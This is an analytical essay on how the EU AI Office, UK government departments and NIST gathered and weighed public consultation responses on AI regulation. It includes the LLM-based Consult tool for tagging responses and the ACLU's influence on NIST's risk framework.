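The European AI Office's *Multi-stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines* (2024) used a questionnaire that was available only in English. The Actuarial Association of Europe has published its completed copy, which shows how the consultation worked. For each prohibited practice, the AI Office split the legal text into elements and asked which needed clarification. It then asked whether respondents knew of an AI system that met every element, and whether they knew of borderline cases. Respondents ticked boxes and could explain each answer in up to 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words.

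The claimant's best chance was the ban on social scoring. The ban applies only to systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The score must also lead to unfavourable treatment that is either disproportionate to the behaviour or occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. She knows that her payments stopped but not which data produced her score, so she cannot say whether the data came from an unrelated context. She could argue that cutting off her income was disproportionate, but she would have to work out from the form that this was the point to make.

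A respondent who thought that no agency should score claimants at all had no tick box for that view. The boxes listed elements of the ban that might need clarification, plus "none of the above". They could still write it in the text box, under a question about what the guidelines should clarify.

The actuaries' association, which represents more than 30,000 people who calculate insurance and pension risks, had an easier time. It named the methods it wanted outside the definition of AI and gave a reason for each. For example, it argued that generalised linear models, a standard statistical tool for setting premiums, are not AI because their parameters stay fixed until a person recalibrates them. An official could turn arguments like this into guidelines with little editing.

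The same submission contains a value judgment that looks like a technical remark and appears among others that are technical. Commenting on the ban on exploiting vulnerable people, the association wrote that using age or disability to set prices matches premiums to risk and "thus supports fairness". A disability group might think it fairer for everyone to pay the same, and actuarial calculations cannot show which view is right.

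The European Commission had reasons for asking narrow questions. Legislators had already settled the legal concepts, so the Commission said it wanted concrete examples and practical problems that guidelines could clear up. It also had little time, because the bans applied from 2 February 2025, less than eight weeks after the consultation closed. And guidelines can only interpret the Act, since widening a ban is a decision for the Parliament and national governments.

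These are good reasons for not asking whether to ban welfare scoring. They don't explain why people had to answer in English, or why someone with a real example had to match it to the legal elements herself. Commission lawyers could have matched a plain account of what happened to those elements, though probably not hundreds of accounts in eight weeks.

### What CEPS did with the answers

The AI Office had told respondents that any summary would use aggregated data and not quote them. CEPS counted the ticked boxes and described the written answers by theme, using phrases such as "many respondents". It did not break the answers down by type of respondent, so readers can't tell whether the "many" who made a demand were banks or rights groups.

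Many respondents to the questions about definitions wanted the Commission to confirm that rule-based software and simple statistical models, such as logistic regression, are not AI. CEPS recommended counting only models with significant complexity and learning ability as AI, and listing examples of non-AI systems. It also suggested considering both a system's technical features and its effects on society. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 place some established uses of linear and logistic regression outside the definition. But the AI Office had raised logistic regression in the questionnaire, so officials already meant to address it before the actuaries and others responded.

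CEPS handled fears and value judgments differently. It reported that "the fear of constant surveillance" and the effect on mental health were significant points of contention over emotion recognition at work and in schools. On social scoring, it recorded "racial profiling and unjust treatment of vulnerable groups, such as single mothers". It also noted that many respondents wanted stricter regulation. But its chapters on the prohibited practices contain no recommendations like those on the definition, and they mostly present these demands as calls for clearer guidelines.

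Respondents who all ask for "clearer guidelines" can still disagree about what should be banned. Banks and payment companies wanted the Commission to state that their fraud detection is outside the ban on predicting crime from profiling. Other respondents named the fraud systems of Dutch and Danish welfare authorities as examples of banned social scoring. CEPS's executive summary correctly reports "strong consensus" on the need to separate legitimate uses from prohibited ones, but this gives officials very little help in deciding where to draw the line.

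Respondents' fears fared better when they named a specific system. CEPS described the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and the risk scores of the French family allowance fund in more detail than most of the commercial examples. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices then included an example of unlawful scoring in which a welfare agency estimates fraud from irrelevant facts such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse. The consultation may not have prompted this example, since the Dutch case was already famous. Still, a description of the Dutch system gave the drafters more to use than a general complaint that welfare scoring is degrading.

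Civil society organisations with lawyers know to word their objections as interpretations of the law. CAIDP Europe, a group that campaigns on AI and rights, asked the Commission to recognise the analysis of language and culture as a possible way of inferring race. The group was objecting to discrimination, but it worded the objection as an interpretation of the ban on sorting people by sensitive characteristics.

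Outsiders could not check the summary against the answers before the guidelines appeared. The Commission published the guidelines in February 2025 and the CEPS analysis in May. People can obtain individual answers by request under the EU's access-to-documents law, and one such request, *Stakeholder consultations on AI guidelines*, succeeded.

### Silence and evidence in the high-risk consultation

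In the summer of 2025 the Commission asked about high-risk systems, including whether legislators should change the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses. This question gave respondents a better opportunity to raise arguments about values, but the Commission applied two rules that favoured keeping the lists unchanged.

The Commission reported that a "substantial number" of stakeholders found the high-risk list adequate, while around 20 percent suggested additions. According to a footnote, it counted people who skipped the question as satisfied, but it did not publish how many did. About 109 of the 547 respondents proposed additions, so if half had skipped the question, some 164 would have said they were content, or 60 percent of those who answered. The Commission's method would put satisfaction at 80 percent. Blank answers were common in the 2024 consultation, where between 39 and 56 percent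 of respondents left the questions about examples of AI systems unanswered. CEPS read those blanks as possible signs of uncertainty or reluctance, which seems more plausible than approval.

The second rule set a threshold for evidence. Before adding a use to the high-risk list, the Commission wanted "not merely technological novelty or public concern, but a demonstrable and comparable risk". This threshold comes from the Act, which allows additions only if the risk is at least equal to that of uses already listed. For bans, the Commission asked whether a practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights and whether other laws leave a gap. That test is partly about values, but the Commission still wanted substantial evidence.

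Several respondents wanted to ban emotion recognition in migration control, which the Act currently treats as high-risk. The European Commission saw no immediate need, citing a "lack of empirical evidence" that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people's rights. Those rules had not yet started to apply, so nobody could have had such evidence. The Commission marked the issue for further consideration, but people subjected to these systems in the meantime bear the risk of waiting. Inductive risk, the risk of harm from acting on a wrong conclusion, matters a great deal here, and the Commission did not say how it weighed an unnecessary ban against a harmful delay.

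The Commission also looked for evidence outside the consultation, in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's database of AI incidents. The database contained 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025, most of them from press coverage. In some, algorithms had wrongly flagged people on housing benefits for fraud. A claimant's experience could therefore count as evidence if a journalist had written about it. The Commission acknowledged that the database was incomplete and not fully verified.

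Several respondents asked why the high-risk list does not explicitly mention systems that manage access to welfare benefits and social housing. The Commission deferred many suggestions about essential services to its guidelines and promised to gather data on actual harms.

The European Commission considered only one gap in the bans serious enough to single out in its conclusions, the lack of a ban on AI systems that generate child abuse images or sexual images of real people without their consent. Several respondents had raised the issue, and the incident database contained many cases. Legislators adopted a ban in the 2026 amendment. It has applied since 2 December 2026, and the Commission now lists it as the ninth prohibited practice. The Commission's review probably did little to bring the ban about, because the Parliament and the governments adopted the amendment only nine days after the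 date of the review, according to the European Parliament.

Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026) reported that the Commission missed a February deadline for the guidelines that the consultation informed and released a draft on 19 May 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), gave the end of 2026 as the target for adoption. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that officials took the consultation into account and will seek further feedback before adopting the text, but this general acknowledgement doesn't help respondents find out what happened to their own comments.

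### What business and civil society asked for

The mix of respondents matters because the groups want different things. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, the political scientists Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) studied responses to the Commission's public consultations. They found that all types of organisation had concerns about AI and supported some form of regulation, but businesses were less worried than the others and preferred looser rules. The difference was larger in countries with more competitive commercial AI sectors.

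A summary that counts respondents will therefore change when the mix of respondents changes, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 30 percent of business respondents and 80 percent of everyone else favour a strict rule. If businesses made up 29 percent of respondents, as in 2020, overall support would be about 66 percent. If they made up 47 percent, as in 2024, it would be about 57 percent. This is a good reason to publish answers by type of respondent, which CEPS did not do.

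Before proposing the 2026 amendment, the European Commission also held a panel of small and medium-sized companies to identify their needs, and a "reality check" at which stakeholders described their experience of applying the Act. The consultations it listed include no similar panel for people whom AI systems assess. These people's experience is just as practical, and they would be no harder to recruit through claimants' unions than small firms are through trade associations.

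### How rights groups won Article 27

Rights groups had more success with the Parliament than with the Commission's questionnaires. The best example is Article 27 of the Act, which requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it.

The Commission's 2021 proposal put most of the duties on the companies that build high-risk systems. It did not require the organisations that use these systems to assess their effect on fundamental rights. In November 2021 more than 110 civil society organisations, led by European Digital Rights, published a joint statement asking, among other things, that every organisation using a high-risk system make this assessment before deployment and publish the result. The demand rested on the claim that somebody should consider people's rights before harm occurs, and it needed no test data.

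The governments left the assessment out of the position they agreed in December 2022. The Parliament included it in its own version in June 2023. Organisations using high-risk systems would have to notify the national authority and, as far as possible, involve representatives of the people likely to be affected, giving them six weeks to respond. Small firms were exempt from this step. An organisation that could not produce a plan to reduce the harms it had found would have to refrain from using the system. In September 2023, while the Parliament and the governments were negotiating, more than 100 academics signed an appeal to keep the assessment. Rights groups had demanded it first, but people with technical and legal credentials were now defending it too.

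The negotiators kept the assessment but cut much of what surrounded it. Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private employer that uses AI to choose among job applicants. The negotiators also removed the duty to refrain from using a system without a plan, and the six weeks for affected groups. The role of those groups now appears only in a recital, a passage that explains a law without creating duties, under which organisations "could involve" their representatives where appropriate.

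In *Connected Conversation*, an account of a discussion among participation campaigners, Liz Steele reported the criticism that the Act lets companies choose whether to engage with the public. The criticism also applies to public bodies under Article 27. Alrawi notes that European Digital Rights and Amnesty International had called for participatory impact assessments, and the legislators accepted the assessment without making participation compulsory.

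Even so, Article 27 gives the claimant something that a technical standard for vendors could not, because the article applies to the agency. If her agency buys new fraud software once the rules apply in December 2027, it will have to state in advance which groups the software could harm, how staff will oversee it and how people can complain. It will then have to send the results to the supervisory authority, but it can write the assessment without speaking to any claimants.

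## How UK consultations on AI weigh expert and mass responses

Since 2023 the UK government has held two large consultations on AI policy. In the first, on how to regulate AI, most respondents supported a new legal duty for regulators, but ministers postponed it. The second was on copyright, and ministers dropped their preferred option after most respondents opposed it. The law on consultation allowed both decisions.

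### What the law requires

UK ministers have no general duty to consult the public, but when they do, courts expect them to do it properly. The tests, called the Gunning principles after one of the claimants, come from a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. A public body must consult while its plans can still change, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow enough time, and conscientiously take the responses into account.

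In 2014 the Supreme Court endorsed the principles and ruled that a consultation by Haringey council was unlawful. The council had asked residents about cutting their help with council tax without mentioning other ways to cover the shortfall. The judges added that a public body may have to explain more to the public, particularly poorer people, than to a local authority.

The principles don't give any response a set weight. A minister may reject what nine in ten respondents want, as long as she considered their reasons with an open mind, and she may change course because of one letter. She may also announce a preferred option before consulting. The principles don't require respondents to supply evidence, so an evidence threshold in a UK consultation is usually the department's own choice.

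### The 2023 white paper

In March 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed that existing regulators should apply five principles, such as fairness and transparency, within their own sectors. It asked the public 33 questions over twelve weeks. The government's response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), reports 409 written replies, of which officials analysed 359 after removing duplicates, blanks and spam. Of the analysed replies, 132 came from larger companies, trade associations and trade unions, and 37 came from small firms. DSIT grouped unions with companies, so the number of union replies is unclear. Individuals sent 63 replies, and charities and campaign groups sent 28, or 8 percent.

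DSIT also met 278 people at 19 roundtables: seven for industry, six for regulators, three for researchers and think tanks, and three for small businesses, civil society and special interest groups. A minister chaired a discussion with citizens during London Tech Week. The roundtables included some people who would probably not have sent a written response. But officials chose whom to invite, whereas members of the People's Panel on AI later that year were chosen by lottery.

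The way officials counted the written replies put some people at a disadvantage. Of the 359 replies, 84 (almost a quarter) were emails that went beyond the consultation's questions or did not refer to them. Officials read these emails and used them in the written summaries, but left them out when calculating proportions. A benefits claimant who only described what had happened to her would have been in this group. Artists' organisations fared better because officials counted their identical or very similar letters about copyright like any other reply.

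DSIT defined the terms it used for shares of respondents, which CEPS had not done for the EU consultation on prohibited practices. "Some" meant between a tenth and a fifth of respondents, "a majority" meant more than half, and "many" meant a lot of people but not more than half. But the summaries on redress and on the proposed duty for regulators do not show whether companies and charities disagreed, so when "most" respondents held a view, readers cannot tell who the rest were.

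Most respondents said that people harmed by AI had no adequate way to challenge it, partly because going to court costs so much. Some wanted an AI ombudsman, an idea that participants in the civil society roundtables strongly supported. The government replied that regulators were already applying the principle of redress and that its work on legal liability was continuing. Its reply to these questions did not mention an ombudsman.

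Most respondents also agreed that legally requiring regulators to have regard to the five principles would strengthen their mandates. In the white paper, the government had already said it expected to introduce such a duty after a trial period. In its response, DSIT said it would not rush to legislate and would first evaluate whether a duty was necessary.

Respondents had more influence on the design of smaller measures. They favoured a regulatory "sandbox", in which regulators help companies while they develop a product, and versions involving several regulators drew the most support. The government then funded a pilot advice service run jointly by four regulators, and said the consultation had helped it decide. It also set aside £10 million for regulators' AI skills, after nearly a quarter of those who answered the question about the duty said regulators would need more resources. It made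 an existing standard for disclosing algorithmic tools compulsory for government departments. In its response, the government also made a case for binding rules on the few companies that build the most capable models, though the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 may have influenced that more than the consultation did.

*High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, Sanchez-Graells's commentary on public procurement, found "very little movement" from the original proposals. That is fair on the main question of whether to legislate. But the changes DSIT did make were mostly ones that people already working with regulators could describe in detail. A claimant who wanted her complaint heard was told about work in progress.

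The UK has no general AI law. After winning the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but by December 2026 ministers had not introduced a bill.

### The copyright consultation

Consultations on technical details attract few people. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* records 65 responses on a tool that helps organisations manage their use of AI. The copyright consultation, which ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, asked whether developers should be able to train AI models on copyright works without permission. It drew 11,520 responses, probably because writers, musicians and illustrators could see that it affected their income.

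The government set out four options and said it preferred option 3. DSIT's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) reports the support for each option among the 10,112 responses submitted through the online form.

| Option | What would happen | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The law stays as it is | 7% |
| 1 | Developers need a licence in all cases | 88% |
| 2 | Developers may use works without permission | 0.5% |
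| 3 | Developers may use works unless the owner opts out | 3% |

Another 1.5 percent chose none of these. Officials later added the preferences stated in emails, which raised support for option 0 to 10 percent and left option 3 at 3 percent, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

DSIT counted more than 3,000 of these responses, just under a third, that drew on template letters or survey answers from campaigns. Officials recorded each one as a separate response and did not discount it. These responses did not decide the result. Even if a full third of all responses, about 3,800, had been templates submitted through the online form in favour of option 1, removing them would still leave option 1 with about 81 percent of the online responses and option 3 with about 5 percent.

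The bigger problem with the percentages is that people chose whether to respond. DSIT acknowledged that the large turnout of creators partly explained the result. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured options 2 and 3. The 88 percent is therefore strong evidence of what organised creators wanted, but not of public opinion.

Officials counted the template responses and also quoted one in the government's report. It argued that option 3 would hurt small creators most because they are the least likely to opt out. The report gives this argument once, alongside submissions from the Motion Picture Association and the trade body UK Music, and notes that a large number of individuals sent it.

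The government promised that a person would read every response without the help of AI. The Intellectual Property Office assembled about 80 officials to do it. They recorded themes, whether each response was positive or negative, and more detailed proposals, such as support for a particular type of licence.

After the consultation, DSIT moved the detailed work to four technical working groups, on technical standards, transparency, licensing and support for creators, with more than 50 members from the creative industries, research and technology. The groups discussed, for example, what a legal duty to disclose training data might include. Thousands of individual illustrators could tell the government they opposed the exception, but the people who could help write its replacement were mostly experts invited by officials.

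### Numbers, evidence and Parliament

In March 2026 the UK government announced that it no longer preferred option 3. It cited strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI sector and abroad.

The number of responses cannot fully explain the government's decision, because it did not adopt option 1, which almost nine in ten online respondents supported. Ministers also knew about the opposition long before they acted on it. In December 2025, almost ten months after the consultation closed, DSIT still said it was considering all options.

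The evidence for option 3 was weak, for reasons officials could have learned from a dozen good submissions. In its report, the UK government concedes that nobody knew how many copyright owners would opt out. If opting out were easy, so many works might become unavailable that developers would gain very little, as several AI companies had warned. If it were difficult, small creators would lose control of their work and the result would resemble option 2. Large AI companies also said that they trained their models outside the UK, usually in the United States, so an exception in British law might not attract much investment.

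The same gaps in evidence counted against option 1 and gave the government a reason to change nothing for now. But on another question in the consultation, the government treated missing evidence as a reason to change the law. Since 1988, UK law has protected works that a computer generates without a human author. Most respondents to that question wanted to end this protection, and the government proposed to do so because it lacked evidence that the protection was still valuable. The government had made a value judgment about who should have to prove their case, and both results were closer to what creators wanted.

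Parliament also put pressure on the government. While the consultation was open, the House of Lords repeatedly voted to add protections for copyright owners to the government's data bill, and the House of Commons removed them. According to Wiggin's *AI and copyright government publishes progress statement following consultation*, the two Houses eventually agreed to legally require the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on all four options before 18 March 2026. Ministers could no longer put off the question, and they gave up option 3 in that report, which they published right at the deadline.

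The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026), published before ministers gave up option 3, describes a well-coordinated campaign by prominent rights holders and treats the progress statement of December 2025 as a sign of its success up to then. The campaign is hard to separate from the votes in Parliament, because the opposition also played out there, as Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI* (2025) notes. Most likely, the campaign gave members of the Lords a cause, Parliament forced the government to justify its choice, and the government had too little evidence to do so. Allies of the respondents to the white paper had no comparable bill to amend.

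The law on AI training has not changed. The government plans to gather more evidence, consider other approaches and work with industry on good practice for disclosing training data.

### How officials turn answers into themes

In both consultations, officials had to turn free text into something they could count. They usually begin by reading some of the responses and listing the arguments that recur. They agree on a name and meaning for each theme, then train a team to tag each response with every theme it contains. Finally, they count the tags and report the most common themes.

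Suppose the claimant writes, "My payments stopped before anybody opened my file, and the letter gave no reason." A coder might accurately tag this "lack of human oversight" and "lack of transparency". But an official who sees only the totals will not learn that the agency stopped the payments before looking at the file, which is what someone drafting a rule would need to know.

Unusual arguments are most at risk in the first step, when analysts draw up the list of themes. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) says that the department's guidance recommends using 100 to 200 responses for this. If one response in every 1,000 makes a certain argument, the chance that it appears in a sample of 200 is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. A coder who finds the argument later can suggest a new theme, but may instead put the response under "other".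 For large consultations, teams sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses at every stage.

### How Consult does the same work

The government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator for AI, a team in DSIT, built a tool called Consult to speed up the analysis of these responses. Consult first draws up a long list of common themes from all the responses to a question, then condenses it. Policy officials then merge, split, rename or add themes. A large language model tags each response with themes from the final list, and a dashboard shows the counts and lets officials read the original text.

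Consult processes every response before anyone settles the list of themes, which is a clear advantage over a person reading only a sample. An unusual argument can still disappear when Consult condenses the list or when officials edit it.

The Incubator for AI has published tests of the tool on real consultations. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, used a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials checked the tool's tags and corrected those they disagreed with. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports a test on a review of the water industry in England and Wales, which received more than 50,000 responses. In the largest test, described in the Incubator's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked 87,738 answers to a consultation on disability benefits.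 Two people checked each answer in a sample of 17,000, and one person checked each of the rest.

All three tests use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found with the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted. If a reviewer gives the claimant's letter both tags but the tool gives it only "lack of transparency", the tool has found half of the reviewer's themes and added no wrong ones, so its score is 2 ÷ (1/0.5 + 1/1), or 0.67.

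| Consultation | Consult compared with reviewers | Two reviewers compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier test |
| Water | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The Incubator for AI concluded from the benefits test that Consult agreed with reviewers more than reviewers agreed with each other. This is less impressive than it sounds because the reviewers were correcting Consult's tags rather than tagging answers from scratch. A reviewer left the tags unchanged for 73 percent of answers. If two reviewers each did so independently, both would leave them unchanged for only about 53 percent (0.73 × 0.73), and they would usually disagree when just one of them made a change. Two people correcting the same draft will tend to agree with the draft more than with each other, even if it is no better than what they would have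 written themselves.

Seeing the tool's answer may also influence a reviewer, particularly one who spends a median of 19 seconds on each response. The Department for Transport tested its own similar tool, which scored 0.75 against people who had coded the responses without seeing its tags and 0.93 against people who had edited its tags. The two tests used different consultation questions, so influence may not explain the whole gap. The lower score is the better guide to how closely such a tool matches independent coders, and it is still respectable, given that people often disagree about themes.

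Consult did less well with personal accounts. A campaign website had asked people how losing Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, would affect their lives. When two reviewers checked each answer, they scored only about 0.48 against each other, and Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against them. In a later round with one reviewer for each answer, Consult scored about 0.86. The Incubator found this encouraging, but a jump that large probably reflects how the reviewers worked more than how well the tool matched answers to themes. The low agreement between reviewers suggests that personal accounts are harder for both people and software to sort into themes than opinions about a policy.

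In the benefits test, Consult also tagged answers from people with and without disabilities with almost equal accuracy. This is evidence against one kind of bias, but it does not show whether the themes captured what disabled people thought was important.

### What a count of themes can lose

In the Scottish test, reviewers tagged 793 answers as "other", meaning that they gave a reason not on the list. Consult used that tag 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "other", they also removed the tag "no reason given", so Consult had recorded an unlisted reason as no reason at all. Makinson and colleagues point out that some of the "other" tags were mistakes. The reviewers also later found that themes covering most of the missing reasons had been on Consult's original long list but were dropped before the final one.

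In the benefits test, reviewers had a "none of the above" option that Consult lacked. They used it for 4.5 percent of answers in the main phase, or roughly 3,200. The Incubator for AI considered this reassuring because it suggested that no common theme was missing. The Incubator also excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of answers from its comparison of rankings, since policymakers pay most attention to the common ones.

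Counting responses makes sense for finding out what most people said, but an argument can be decisive even if only one person makes it. Suppose 9,000 people write that a benefits rule is unfair, and one welfare adviser points out that it would stop payments to people in hospital, who cannot answer the agency's letters. The adviser's point would rank last in any count, although it is the one most likely to make an official rewrite the rule. If a vendor's engineer spotted a mathematical error in the draft, that point would rank just as low.

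Organisations have some protection against this. During the water review, the team read stakeholders' responses in detail by hand as well as using Consult. A regulator or water company could therefore expect a person to consider its full argument, while a householder depended more on the list of themes. Officials can justify reading long technical submissions more carefully, but the adviser in the example might not get that closer reading if she writes in her own name.

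A UK government press release said that departments would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials checking every response by hand, though officials would still review the themes and how the tool had sorted the responses. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says that the team cannot currently take on new consultations and plans a wider release in 2027.

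None of this necessarily breaches the Gunning principles. Ministers may rely on summaries, and a tool that processes every response could produce a better one than a tired team reading a sample. But if a summary omits an argument that should have changed the decision, it is harder to show that anyone considered the responses conscientiously. The Department for Transport's tool partly addresses this by searching for rare themes, which the department calls "golden insights", as well as the main ones. Officials can then read the responses containing those rare themes in full before they decide.

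## How NIST handles comments on its AI guidance

NIST, the US standards agency, posts the comments on its AI guidance online and says that its next draft reflects them. Readers have to compare the drafts to see what effect a particular comment had. American agencies generally have to respond to significant comments when they make binding rules, but NIST's AI guidance is not binding. In Britain, a court can overturn a decision if ministers ignored the responses to their own consultation, but NIST faces no comparable test.

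### How voluntary guidance gains legal effects

In the defence act for 2021, Congress directed NIST to develop "a voluntary risk management framework" for trustworthy AI, according to the law firm Wiley's *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*. However, the law firm Faegre Drinker's *NIST Releases New Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework for Comment* (2022) notes that earlier NIST frameworks became the basis of binding rules, such as New York's 2017 cybersecurity regulation for financial firms.

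Texas did something similar in its 2025 AI law. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, or with another recognised framework. NIST can therefore change what counts as a defence in Texas by publishing a new edition, without a vote by the state's legislators.

Agencies can also write the framework into contracts, and a court deciding whether a vendor was careless may treat widely used guidance as evidence of good practice. If the benefits claimant sued the company whose software flagged her, the company's lawyers might cite the framework, which she could have commented on years earlier.

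### From open questions to a final text

NIST usually starts with a request for information, a list of questions it publishes before drafting anything. It did this for the AI Risk Management Framework in July 2021 and supplied a template for the answers. A copy that Englander and Wang (2021) filled in has columns for the responder's name and organisation, the relevant section "if applicable", and the comment with its rationale. Englander and Wang used the template's room for general points to urge NIST to contact AI safety researchers.

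NIST also warned on the template that it would publish every comment unedited, so people should leave out personal information. Leaving it out protects commenters, but most of the claimant's evidence is personal, such as the letter she received and the dates when her payments stopped. She could have commented anonymously, as two people did on the first draft, but she would still have had to remove the details that let others check her account.

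NIST held a workshop on its AI Risk Management Framework in October 2021 and published a concept paper in December. It released a first draft in March 2022 and a second in August, and took comments on each for about six weeks. It also held two more workshops, and published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. NIST said the text reflected about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations.

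### Comments on a line and comments on the premise

NIST could most easily use comments that proposed new wording. In its comments on the second draft, Amazon Web Services supplied replacement text for a passage on how the framework relates to other standards. NIST's staff could accept, edit or reject the text in perhaps a few minutes.

NIST did not always accept comments that followed its format. The Center for Cybersecurity Standards listed its comments by page and line, "in accordance with the format provided". It asked NIST to add people with disabilities to the list of readers who should be able to understand the framework. The final list names senior executives, government officials, leaders of non-governmental organisations and people who are not AI professionals, but not people with disabilities. NIST may have thought that people who are not AI professionals already included them.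 The addition would have taken only a few words, so the format is unlikely to explain the refusal.

The format matters more when a commenter disagrees with the premise of a draft. ACLU (2022), the American Civil Liberties Union's comment on the second draft, is a letter with more than 60 footnotes, many citing computer science papers. NIST accepted letters as well as templates, so the ACLU could comment this way. But staff could act on the letter only by changing particular passages, and the ACLU objected mainly to assumptions that ran through the whole draft.

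One assumption was that an organisation would normally go ahead with its AI system and manage the risks. The ACLU pointed out that NIST's diagram of a system's life had no "off-ramp". Its example was software that detects fraudulent benefit claims. It might cost millions to build, millions more to audit, and still more in payments to people whose benefits the agency had wrongly denied. The agency could spend less by not using the software, even if it paid out more in benefits. An agency could check this factual claim against its own accounts.

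The ACLU did much of the work of turning its concerns into edits by naming the sections it wanted NIST to change. Some of its requests can be traced in version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework.

| What the ACLU asked for in September 2022 | What NIST published in January 2023 |
|---|---|
| Treat affected communities as key decision-makers, not as "consultative" | NIST dropped the word, but described these groups as a separate audience that informs the primary one |
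| Make retiring a system a normal part of risk management | NIST included a process for safely decommissioning systems among the tasks of governance |
| Keep comparing the system with non-AI alternatives | NIST told organisations to take viable non-AI alternatives into account when managing risks |
| Recognise the workers who label training data | NIST still left them out of its list of people who collect and process data |
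| Stop implying, through a "pro-innovation" stance, that high-tech solutions are better | NIST kept "pro-innovation" among the framework's attributes |

A match between the columns doesn't prove that the ACLU caused the change, since the second draft already addressed some of these points and other commenters may have asked for the same things. Still, it seems fairly clear that NIST was willing to add steps for organisations to carry out but let them decide whether to use AI. The change to "consultative" is the best example, because the ACLU objected to the role NIST gave affected communities and NIST changed mainly the wording.

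The ACLU also doubted that a voluntary framework could work, calling it unrealistic to expect companies to choose not to seek profit from a tool they had invested in. NIST could not have resolved this objection by editing the framework, because Congress had ordered a voluntary one. The European Commission was in the same position when people used a consultation on guidelines to ask for wider bans. Officials at both bodies were right that they lacked the power to grant these requests, but they could have published a list of such objections and sent it to the legislators who had that power.

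### Who commented

NIST's lists of commenters suggest that rights groups joined the process late. *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) has 90 entries, including Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce. More than a quarter are individuals. A few are non-profit organisations, such as the Future of Life Institute, but none is a civil rights or disability group. The 76 entries in *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* include at least four rights groups: the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Innocence Project. By then NIST had already organised the framework around four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which it kept.

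In 2024 NIST consulted on the Generative AI Profile, a companion to the framework for systems that produce text, images and other content. The list in NIST (2024) has 82 entries. Five come from groups that work on rights, equality or consumer protection, including Queer in AI and the National Fair Housing Alliance, which wrote jointly with another organisation. At least nine come from organisations concerned mainly with the dangers of advanced AI, such as METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. No disability organisation appears on any of the three lists.

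These lists don't capture everyone who had influence. Researchers at the Urban Institute, a non-profit policy organisation, had a listening session with NIST about the concept paper, and wrote in *Comments on NIST Initial Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2022) that the first draft had addressed many of their points well. A public working group of more than 2,500 members helped to develop the profile, according to JD Supra. The consumer advocate Garcia (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, praised the whole approach as open and transparent. Organisations that already had staff following NIST seem to have found it easy to talk to, but we can't infer much from this about people who had never heard of it.

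It is harder to trace comments into the profile. In response to an earlier request for information that fed into the draft, the digital rights group CDT (2024) asked NIST to encourage better tests of AI in languages other than English. In the final profile, NIST warns that language models may perform less well in other languages and in some dialects, but it does not supply the tests. Comments may also have led NIST to cut material. Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks* counted more than 400 suggested actions in the draft, and the final version has just over 200. NIST did not explain each cut, so readers cannot tell which commenters wanted them.

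### Bias as a human and institutional problem

NIST's work on bias is evidence that a technical body can learn from people outside its field. In June 2021 it published a draft of Special Publication 1270, a guide to identifying and managing bias in AI. Civil rights and technology groups objected to the draft's idea of "model risk". FedScoop's *Civil rights organizations want nondiscrimination steps laid out in NIST's AI guidance* reported that the term traditionally means the risk of losing money by using an inaccurate model. The groups wanted it to include the risk of discriminatory outcomes. ISO's definition of risk has a similar problem, since it also concerns effects on the organisation's own objectives.

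The ACLU also commented, as did PEAT (2021), a project on disability and employment funded by the US Department of Labor. NIST revised the guide in March 2022 to reflect the public comments, according to ANSI (2022), the private body that coordinates American standards work.

In the final version, NIST divides bias into three kinds. Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative data or flawed calculations. Human bias comes from the way people think, including how they interpret a system's output. Systemic bias comes from institutions whose ordinary procedures favour some groups over others, even if nobody intends it. One of NIST's examples is infrastructure that people with disabilities cannot easily use because its designers never considered them.

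All three kinds of bias could apply to the claimant's case. If the training data contained few people from her region, the software's errors would be statistical. Her caseworker's habit of treating a flag as a decision is a human bias. The agency's rule that payments stop before anyone opens the file might be systemic if it harms some groups much more than others. An engineer who tested only the software would find only the statistical errors.

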